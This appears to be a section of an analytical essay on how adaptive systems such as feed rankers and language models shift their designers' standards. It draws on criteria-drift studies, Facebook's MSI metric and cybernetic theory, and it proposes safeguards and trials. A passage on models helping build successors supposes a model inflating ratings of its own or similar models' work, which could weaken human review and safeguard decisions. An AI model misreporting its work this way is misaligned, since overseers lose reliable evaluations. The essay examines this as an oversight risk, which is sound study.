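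OpenAI also wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier, and that this use would become a larger part of its safety work. The machine changed people's habits, and those habits changed its designers' priorities, as the cybernetic argument predicts. But the company may have cared about users' welfare all along and only learned where users were at risk. The account is OpenAI's own, written after public embarrassment, so it is better evidence of what the company did than of its reasons.

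### Criteria drift

Judging a machine's outputs can also change people's criteria for a good one. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine practitioners as they graded the outputs of a language model that extracted names from tweets. They used EvalGen, a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks and kept the checks that best matched their grades.

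The researchers observed what they called criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading leads them to change the criteria. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after noticing new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. Two of them at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

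Adding a criterion after finding a new kind of mistake is learning. The looser rule about proper nouns is harder to classify. The two practitioners may have realised that an occasional "shoes" beside "Nike" and "Chicago" would do no harm, or they may have relaxed their standard because the model kept failing to meet it. Their grades fit both explanations. Asking them whether they would accept the same list from a human assistant would help to distinguish the two.

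Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover common errors, and to courts, whose standards keep developing as new cases arrive. However, the participants worked only briefly, on a task the researchers supplied. Criteria for an unfamiliar task might change quickly at first and then hardly at all. Some participants also resisted changing their criteria. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

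EvalGen also used GPT-4 to suggest criteria, and eight of the nine participants were pleased with how well these matched what they wanted. One participant first complained that seven suggestions were too many, then deleted some and found the rest covered everything. The suggestions may have matched what participants already wanted, or they may have influenced what participants wanted. The study had no comparison group, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

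In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara ran a controlled comparison between people who labelled texts on subjective questions unaided and people who could see a language model's suggested labels. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. Models scored better when the researchers graded them against these labels. But people may accept a suggestion to save effort and go back to their own judgement once the suggestions stop.

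### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal he gave Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Lincoln Daily News, *Facebook to emphasize friends, not news*). He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. Internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) show that the company was also motivated by a fear that people would eventually leave, as comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017.

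Facebook measured such interactions with a points system known as MSI. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff built the first version in just over a month, using experiments and a survey of more than 69,000 people. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a comment with at least about five different words earned 30, whether it was an insult or a condolence. Interactions between strangers counted for less. Before that reduction, a photo with 100 likes earned 100 points, while a post that started an argument with four such comments earned 120.

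In surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had become worse. A November memo found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that it had increased the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80% because of the new ranking.

Facebook revised the system several times. One component, "downstream MSI", favoured posts that were likely to attract comments or further shares as people reshared them. In spring 2020 the company reduced this component's influence on posts about politics and health. A team then proposed extending the change to other posts. Its leader, Anna Stepanov, wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but that Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Later that year Facebook planned to cut the value of the angry reaction to zero. In 2021 it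 announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

The decision Stepanov described comes closest to capture of anything in this record. Facebook had introduced MSI as a means of improving people's well-being, but two years later it was using MSI to decide whether a repair was acceptable. Ruth's team does the same when it drops a new objective because watch time falls.

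But Facebook's standard may not have changed, since it had wanted more engagement from the start. In early 2019 its ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased "sessions", the number of times people opened Facebook, and preferred another approach. A team that had come to value MSI for its own sake would not have judged it by sessions. The Information reports that Facebook also trained a model to demote posts that users would call "bad for the world". The model worked in early tests, but it reduced sessions. Facebook could find out what users thought of its feed, but deciding how much engagement to give up to improve it was harder.

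Public criticism also influenced the revisions. When staff were deciding whether an angry reaction should earn zero or half a point, they asked the communications department which would be easier to defend. U.S. News was likewise responding partly to outside pressure when it rewrote its formula after law schools withdrew.

Many employees kept their own standards. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" that one employee wrote in May 2018. The employee wrote that so many experiments had shown the value of ranking that people often accepted it as "an article of faith", and that even asking the question felt slightly blasphemous. Use fell immediately wherever Facebook turned ranking off, but the employee argued that ranking had made friendship less meaningful. Because the algorithm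 hides posts that don't interest you, adding a friend has no downside, and it means only that this person might someday share something interesting. An experiment that measures use would not detect this change. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments, so the presentation shows that belief in the company's metrics was widely shared but that people were willing to argue about it.

### Bonuses and careers

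Before 2019, Facebook calculated bonuses from six factors, including user growth and increased sharing. Lev-Ram (2019) reports in *Facebook’s Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on ‘Social’ Progress* that the company then switched to four broader goals, including progress on major social issues. Facebook gave none of the new goals a fixed weight, and its chief technology officer admitted that there was no easy formula for measuring progress.

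Frances Haugen, the former product manager who gave the internal documents to Congress, claimed in 2021 that bonuses still depended on MSI. "If you hurt MSI, a bunch of people aren't going to get their bonuses," she said, quoted in The Nation Thailand's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary*. Facebook replied that she had worked there for less than two years and had no direct reports (Prasad, Murphy and colleagues, 2021). That casts doubt on how much she knew, but doesn't show how the company calculated bonuses. The goals announced in 2019 were vague enough to be compatible with her claim.

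If bonuses did depend on MSI, employees would have had a reason to protect it whatever they believed. That pressure should ease when the bonus formula changes. The 2019 change could have tested this, but outsiders can't tell how much anyone's incentives changed because there were no fixed weights.

Pay can also change a company's standard without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a team has ten members, five who care mainly about the metric and five who care mainly about users' regrets. Each year one of those who care about regrets leaves over a poor bonus, and the company hires someone who cares mainly about the metric. After three years the team is split eight to two and will probably choose different objectives. Haugen made a similar point when she said that people stay or leave because of what they earn. A study that followed only the people who stayed would miss this change.

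### Models that help build their successors

A language model can help write its successor's code, grade its answers and comment on the rules its developers train it to follow. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human code review has become the bottleneck, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

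Suppose a team has ten hours a week for reviewing. With 20 changes to check, it can spend half an hour on each, but with 100 it has only six minutes. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators had ten minutes per program and misjudged 31% of the programs before the model's training and 46% afterwards. Professional reviewers know their own code and have better tools, so those figures don't apply to them directly. But a hurried reviewer is more likely to accept the model's way of doing things, and the next model may then learn from the code she accepted.

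A company could also have its models grade the work that goes into their successors. In an invented example, a model rates how much of the company's research it leads, and the share rises from 5% to 30% in six months. The model might rate a similar model's work too highly. A constant bias would not easily explain so large a rise, but a change in how the model made its ratings could. People could check for such a change by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings. The share would only measure progress, but it could influence an objective if the company used it to decide how fast to proceed or what safeguards to require.

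Claude also has some part in writing the rules. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution that it gets feedback on such documents from current Claude models. Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution, so earlier versions of the rules helped form the opinions it is asking for. This weakens the feedback, but it may still be useful, since a model can identify two conflicting rules even if training taught it to approve of both. Anthropic's staff decide which suggestions to accept, and The Decoder reports that the company sees itself on a path where people keep control of the direction. How far Claude's comments have changed what the staff want is unknown.

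### Following designers over time

No published study appears to have tracked designers' standards over years of working with a machine. The evidence comes from short experiments and from documents that companies or whistleblowers released. The documents record decisions and arguments, but seldom what people valued before the machine was running. Leaked documents also tend to be about controversies, so they may make both the harm and the internal resistance look more common than they were.

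Researchers could begin with people who grade a model's outputs, because there are enough of them for a randomised trial. Several hundred graders would first write down what makes a good news summary and grade the same 100 summaries. For the next six months, half would work with a model that writes smooth summaries but leaves out important facts, and half with one that includes the facts but writes clumsily. Everyone would then grade the original 100 again, mixed with summaries by people and other models, without knowing who or what wrote each one.

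If both groups of graders changed in the same way, they probably learned something about summaries in general. If each group became more tolerant of the fault its own model had, even in summaries written by people, the machine changed their standards. The researchers would test the graders again after a month away from the work, since a temporary habit should fade. They would also ask the graders to explain any changed grades, and show those explanations to people who had used neither model. If an explanation convinces these outsiders, the change is more likely to reflect learning than capture.

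A second comparison would test whether graders had changed their standards or were only responding to pressure. Some graders in each group would receive bonuses when their model's approval score rose. If their grades returned to normal as soon as the bonuses stopped, the money would have changed what they reported but not what they thought was good. The researchers would keep testing people who quit, in case those who objected most were the first to leave.

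Even a clear result would apply only to graders, who usually don't choose a company's objectives. Executives and senior engineers choose them, but researchers can rarely assign these people's working conditions at random. A company could still ask them to judge the same sealed set of feeds or conversations each year, without showing them the metrics. That would show whether their judgement had changed, but not whether the machine was the cause.

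## What design guidance the cybernetic view adds

A team can take precautions against a change in its own standards without first proving that one has occurred. But precautions take time, and a team that already runs experiments and surveys its viewers may be doing enough. The cybernetic view is useful to such a team only if it leads to a precaution the team isn't already taking.

### A test for added guidance

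A practice counts as added guidance here if it follows from treating the designer as part of the system, but not from treating only the users as part of it. Someone must also be able to check whether a team has carried it out.

Penalties for shifting users' preferences fail this test because a team has reason to use them even if its own standards never change. Advice to stay humble about one's objective also fails, because nobody can check whether a team has followed it. A rule that the people who set an objective can't be its only judges would pass, because it guards against changes in those people and an outsider can check the minutes to see who took part in the judging.

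The cybernetic view adds design guidance when counting the designer as part of the system gives a team a reason to do something that ordinary feedback engineering would leave out. The practice itself need not come from cybernetics. Firms hire outside auditors, and many scientists register their hypotheses before collecting data, without any help from the field. Whether the practice works has to be judged separately.

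### The designer as one more variable

A sceptic can accept that machines change their designers but deny that this calls for a new kind of theory, since a control model can always take another variable. In Kanwal and Tran's model, for example, a person's preferences and beliefs change together with the world around her. These changes depend partly on the system's action, such as recommending a video, and partly on how it presents information and options, such as starting the next video automatically. The model includes users, but designers and institutions decide the presentation from outside it. The sceptic can include the designers by adding a variable for their state, which responds to the world and determines how the system presents information and options.

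The tools for acting on such a model also exist. Kydland and Prescott proposed policy rules that Congress could change only after a two-year delay, which restrains the policymaker rather than the public. Economists have studied how to pay people so that they don't neglect work their employer can't measure. Machine-learning teams keep some test data sealed so that they can't tune a model to it.

Suppose that the weight on watch time in Ruth's feed was 50 in January and is now 60, and that each review multiplies the excess over 50 by 1.2. An engineer would treat this as an unstable loop and damp it, perhaps by averaging each recommended weight with January's 50. The next recommendation of 62 would then become 56, the following review would bring the weight to 53.6, and the excess would continue to shrink.

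### What the larger model leaves open

Averaging with 50 is a good idea only if 50 was a good weight. The larger model predicts where the weight will go with and without the averaging, but not which result is better. If the team had good evidence for raising the weight, the engineer's averaging has weakened a correction. Nobody can call the movement drift without a standard for judging it. The engineer could add that standard to the model as another variable, but she would then need a reason to prefer one value of it to another.

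Much of the sceptic's case still stands after this reply, because predicting what designers will do requires no second-order theory and cybernetics does not provide the missing standard. Cybernetics does draw attention to whoever chooses that standard. Von Foerster complained that people escape responsibility for such choices by working in hierarchies where nobody can tell who decided, or by claiming that they had no choice. He preferred people to say, "Among the many choices I had, I decided on 'X.'"

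A team can put this into practice by recording who chose the objective, which alternatives they rejected and why. An entry that attributes the choice to the data would not be acceptable. The record would give later critics something specific to dispute, though it would not make the choice a good one.

### A regulator with a model of itself

The cybernetician Mick Ashby (2022), in *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm*, argues that von Foerster's "observer" is too vague to be useful in practice, because people observe things for many different purposes. He starts instead with a regulator, meaning anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, and works out which models it needs.

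Mick Ashby builds on a theorem that Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and cybernetician, and Mick Ashby looks after his digital archive. The 1970 paper proved that, under broad conditions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates, and so must be a model of it. The theorem does not show that an adequate regulator needs a model.

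In Mick Ashby's scheme, a simple regulator has a model of the system it controls, and a reflexive regulator also has a model of itself. His example of a reflexive regulator is the committee that sets American interest rates, which normally meets every six weeks. If its next meeting were six months away, it would have to account for the longer gap when choosing today's rate. A two-armed robot with a model of itself could detect that one arm had failed and finish the job with the other. An ethical regulator also has a model of acceptable behaviour. It checks each intended action against that model and blocks any that violate it.

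Mick Ashby concedes that an engineer could put all the information about the regulator into its model of the outside system, as the sceptic argues. He would still keep that information separate, because engineers may want to reuse the regulator elsewhere and because a machine controls its own parts directly but has to predict what its surroundings will do. These are sensible engineering reasons, but they have little to do with whether a designer's standards change.

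His examples of self-knowledge concern abilities and timing. The committee knows when it will next meet but may not know whether it has come to tolerate more inflation than it once did. A model of acceptable behaviour would help if it stayed fixed, but by his own account it can change. He suggests that a child who sees people harm others without consequences is likely to come to find such harm acceptable. Nothing in his regulator monitors the model for this kind of change, which is the kind the designer loop would produce.

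Ruth's team could still use the idea by keeping a one-page description of itself. It would list how each person's pay depends on the metric, what they see every day, what they almost never see, and how long they have worked with the feed. This description would pass the test because it is about the designers and anyone can check it against the payroll and the dashboards. Mick Ashby calls the claim that his approach is more useful a falsifiable hypothesis, but he reports no test of it.

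### W. Ross Ashby's second feedback loop

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked how a brain learns to behave suitably when no reflex has prepared it. A kitten meeting a fire for the first time may spit at it, sniff at it or walk almost into it, but later it settles at a comfortable distance. Ashby explained this with two feedback loops. In the first, the animal acts and responds to the result. If a vital variable leaves its safe range, as when the kitten gets too hot, the second loop keeps changing the way the animal responds until the variable stays within its limits. Di Paolo (2006) calls this double feedback.

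Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate the principle. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position controlled the current sent to the other three. After a push, the magnets returned to the centre under some connection settings and swung further and further away under others. When a magnet reached about 45 degrees, a switch changed the settings to values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switches offered 390,625 combinations.

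In one demonstration with a single unit, the operator reversed a connection so that the magnet ran away. The first new setting happened to bring it back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked.

A video feed could work similarly. It would adjust to clicks all day, but if more than 20% of surveyed viewers regretted how they spent the evening, it would try new ranking weights until the figure fell below 20%. This may be good engineering, but it fails the test because a designer entirely outside the system could choose the 20% limit and never revisit it. The homeostat also changes its settings but not the limits its builder chose.

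The method can also go wrong without anyone noticing. The homeostat keeps the first settings that hold its magnets within their limits, regardless of why those settings work. Similarly, regret can fall because viewers have better evenings or because they have stopped minding bad ones, as with Ruth, who in December would report no regret at all.

### Enough responses for the disturbances

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what any regulator can achieve. Suppose viewers become dissatisfied for 12 reasons and the team can make only three different changes to the feed. If no change has the same result for two different reasons, at least 12/3 = 4 different results will remain, however the team matches changes to reasons. To bring every viewer to the same result, the team would need at least 12 changes.

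The limit applies to information too. A team that sees only watch time can't respond differently to a viewer who is glad she watched for 70 minutes and one who regrets it. Dubberly and Pangaro extend the idea to design teams, asking whether the members together have enough variety to reach their goal.

This is a good argument for measuring more than one thing, but it fails the test because it applies to every regulator, whether or not the machine affects the person in charge. It concerns only what a team can do, and a team with a hundred measures and a hundred possible responses could still have come to care only about minutes. The arithmetic is also hard to apply, since nobody knows how to count the responses available to a design team.

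### Increasing the number of choices

In his Paris address, von Foerster ended his discussion of undecidable questions with a rule: always try to act so as to increase the number of choices. He distinguished moral codes, which people use to tell others what to do, from ethics, in which people can tell only themselves what to do. The rule is therefore meant for whoever is acting, including a designer.

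However, nobody can check whether a team has followed von Foerster's rule without first deciding which choices to count. Forty more talk shows on Ruth's page would give her more to watch but make bicycle repair harder to find. One button that turned off personal recommendations might matter more than all forty shows. Some good decisions also remove choices. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice wants her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, and Kydland and Prescott's government does better when it can't change policy at will. Read literally, the rule would count against a team that committed to a limit in advance.

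Dubberly and Pangaro make the rule more specific. They want designers to create systems that other people can go on designing, such as the 1967 signage system for Schiphol Airport, which its designers left open for others to extend. A video service could similarly let viewers choose what their feed maximises. An outsider could check whether it does, but the reason to offer the choice is that viewers differ and change, so it would make sense even if the designers never differed or changed.

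### Conversation and double-loop learning

A team may consult viewers simply because the feed affects them, but that is again a reason about users. Consultation passes the test when it can change the team's own aim. Viewers, creators and others would have to be free to challenge the objective as well as particular recommendations, and the team would have to answer in writing so that an outsider could read the objections and the answers. Some participants should be new to the service, because people who use the feed for long enough can come to defend it, as Ruth would by December.

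Dubberly and Pangaro argue that innovative design needs conversations about goals, means, the language people use and which conversations to hold. They also want designers to discuss both what to conserve and what to change. It helps to do this early, because a team that has written down what it wants to keep is less likely to lose it without noticing.

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, gave similar advice, based on a distinction they drew from Ashby between single-loop and double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, people correct an error without questioning the goals and values behind their actions, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. In double-loop learning, they reconsider those goals and values, like someone asking whether 20°C is the right setting. Double-loop learning goes further than Ashby's second loop, which changes a system's settings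 to keep its vital variables within limits that nobody reconsiders.

Argyris and Schön also distinguished the theory people profess from the theory that explains what they do. A team can compare the two by auditing its past decisions. Ruth's team may say it wants contented viewers, but if it has rejected every change that lowered watch time, the theory that explains its decisions is that watch time comes first. Facebook's refusal to launch a repair that would have materially reduced MSI would be useful evidence in such an audit.

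Double-loop learning does not by itself protect a team from capture, because a team that stops caring about regret has also changed the values behind its actions. An audit would show that its professed and actual aims agree, but possibly because the team had started to profess what it was already doing. The team therefore has to compare its decisions with the aims it professed earlier as well as those it professes now. Argyris and Schön relied largely on case studies and their own work with organisations, which shows how such discussions go but not how much they improve results.

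### Practices aimed at the designer

Other fields have spent longer studying how people become attached to their own decisions. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people tend to persist with a failing course of action after investing in it. They also cite a review of many studies that found this effect across economic decisions. Four practices might counter this attachment in people who set objectives.

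One piece of guidance is to write down the criteria for success before seeing any results. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested this in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), in which people assessed candidates for jobs such as police chief. Participants favored the man by deciding that whatever qualifications he happened to have were the ones the job required. When they committed to criteria before learning the candidate's sex, the discrimination disappeared. A team makes a similar mistake if it decides, after watch time has risen, that watch time was what mattered.

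Medical trials provide similar evidence. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the difference.

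Shankar and colleagues found that people discover some of their criteria only by grading outputs, so written criteria can't be final. A team can allow amendments if it dates each one, records which output prompted it, and grades some old outputs under both the old and new criteria.

A team can also bring in reviewers who have not worked with the system. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. Banks whose senior managers had left were more likely to recognise bad loans and write them off. Perhaps people who hadn't approved the loans could judge them more clearly. But new managers also have a reason to take losses early, while they can still blame their predecessors, so a reviewer who is free of one incentive may still have others.

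The case for scheduled reviews of the objective is weaker. They keep a team from forgetting to reconsider the objective, but if the team's standard has changed, it will judge the objective by the changed standard. If each review adds to this drift, more frequent reviews will speed it up. Scheduled reviews are useful mainly as occasions to apply criteria or bring in outside reviewers.

Finally, a team can set limits in advance that force a review. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) used a business exercise to compare ways of getting people to abandon a losing course of action. One method that helped was setting a minimum target beforehand, with a change of policy if results fell short. The participants had no careers or bonuses at stake, so the effect might be smaller on a real team, especially one that could move the limit.

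When something crosses the homeostat's limit, the machine's settings change. Crossing such a limit here forces a review, and the designers lose the decision about the objective until somebody else has examined it.

### The practices compared

None of this evidence comes from people who set objectives for adaptive machines. The table lists each practice with its source because several would pass only in a stricter form than originally proposed.

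| Practice | Source | Does it pass the test? | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties and budgets for preference change | Alignment research | No, it follows from including users | Simulations for penalties, none for budgets |
| New settings when vital variables leave their limits | Ross Ashby | No, an outside designer could set the limits | The homeostat, for magnets |
| Enough responses for the disturbances | Ross Ashby | No, it applies to any regulator | A mathematical proof, but no test on teams |
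| A regulator with a model of itself | Mick Ashby | Only if it covers the designers' incentives and exposure | No test reported |
| Increasing the number of choices | Von Foerster | No, nobody can check it as stated | Argument only |
| A record of who chose the objective and why | Adapted from von Foerster | Yes | Argument only |
| Conversation with those affected | Dubberly and Pangaro | Only if they can challenge the objective and get written answers | Argument and experience |
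| Comparing decisions with professed aims | Argyris and Schön | Yes, if the aims are dated | Mainly case studies |
| Criteria written before seeing results | Research practice | Yes | A hiring experiment and a before-and-after comparison of medical trials |
| Reviewers not exposed to the system | Auditing | Yes | Indirect, from changes of bank managers |
| Dated reviews of the objective | Management practice | Yes, but may speed up drift if used alone | Weak |
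| Limits that force a review | Research on failing decisions | Yes | A business exercise |

The practices with the best evidence came from outside cybernetics. The cybernetic view gives a reason to apply them to the choice of an objective, where teams may not think to use them. A sceptic could arrive at the same practices by treating designers as biased judges, as psychologists already do. But the sceptic would also be treating designers as people whom the machine can change, so the two views would differ little except in name.

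### Ruth's team with these practices in place

In January, before anyone sees results from the feed, the team writes that a good evening is one the viewer would choose again the next day. It records who agreed to use watch time as a stand-in for this, and that they rejected a survey score because too few people answer surveys. It also notes that everyone's bonus depends on watch time.

The team then collects records of 200 evenings, with the viewers' own comments, and judges 90 of the evenings good. Three people from the company's maps division, who never see the watch-time charts and whose pay doesn't depend on them, review the same records and judge 88 good. Everyone's judgements go into a sealed file.

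The team sets two limits. The maps group must review the objective if more than 20% of viewers in their first month say they regret their evenings, or if the weight on watch time moves more than 10 points from where it started. The team chose new viewers for the first limit because the feed has had less time to change them. Only the maps group can change these limits, and it must give its reasons.

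By December nobody has crossed the regret limit, but the weight has risen from 50 to 62. Everyone judges the 200 evenings again without seeing the earlier results. The maps group approves 91, about as many as in January, while the team now approves 130. Most of the 40 evenings the team has added are long sessions of talk shows.

This shows that the team's judgement has changed relative to the outsiders', but not whether the change is good, so the maps group asks the team for reasons. For 12 of the evenings, the team explains that the viewers work night shifts, so a session at 3 a.m. is an ordinary evening for them. The maps group hadn't thought of that, and accepts all 12. For the other 28, the team can say only that the viewers kept watching, which it had written in January was not enough.

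The team has learned something about night workers and has probably lowered its standard for talk shows. Ordinary experiments would have measured how much people watched under each ranking, but would not have shown that the team's own idea of a good evening had changed. The team can abandon its January criteria, since keeping them forever would preserve its earlier mistakes, but it must give a reason.

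These precautions have drawbacks. The maps group may misjudge evenings because it knows little about video, and after several reviews its members will have been exposed too, so the company would have to replace them. A determined team could also write criteria in January that are vague enough to fit whatever the feed later did, such as "Viewers should have a good experience."

### A trial of the practices

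A useful trial would compare these practices with good ordinary engineering. If it compared them with doing nothing, any benefit might come from the extra time spent thinking about users.

Researchers could recruit small teams of product designers. Each team would run a recommender for a simulated service for three months and earn bonuses as watch time rose. All the teams could run experiments and survey users. Half would also write criteria in advance, accept preset limits and answer to unexposed reviewers. The other half would spend the same number of hours on further experiments and surveys.

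The researchers would know what the simulated users valued. For half the teams in each group, watch time would at some point start to rise because the feed was leading users into habits they would originally have rejected. For the other half, it would rise because the feed was finding things users had always liked. The trial would have to count false alarms as well as missed harms, because a practice that only made designers suspicious would help them catch the harmful changes but also lead them to interfere with the harmless ones.

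Suppose half of the teams using ordinary engineering would keep the harmful objective, and the added practices would cut this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 93 teams in each group for the harmful case, or 372 in total with the harmless case included. Testing each practice separately would require more teams. If the extra surveys and experiments worked as well as the added practices, the sceptic would be right that a team gains nothing in practice by counting itself as part of the system.

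Even a good result would not show whether the practices survive in a real company, where the people they restrain often have the power to drop them. To test this, a company with many products could introduce the practices to its product teams in random order over several years. Independent judges would compare the objectives the teams chose before and after, and researchers would record which teams had stopped opening the sealed file.
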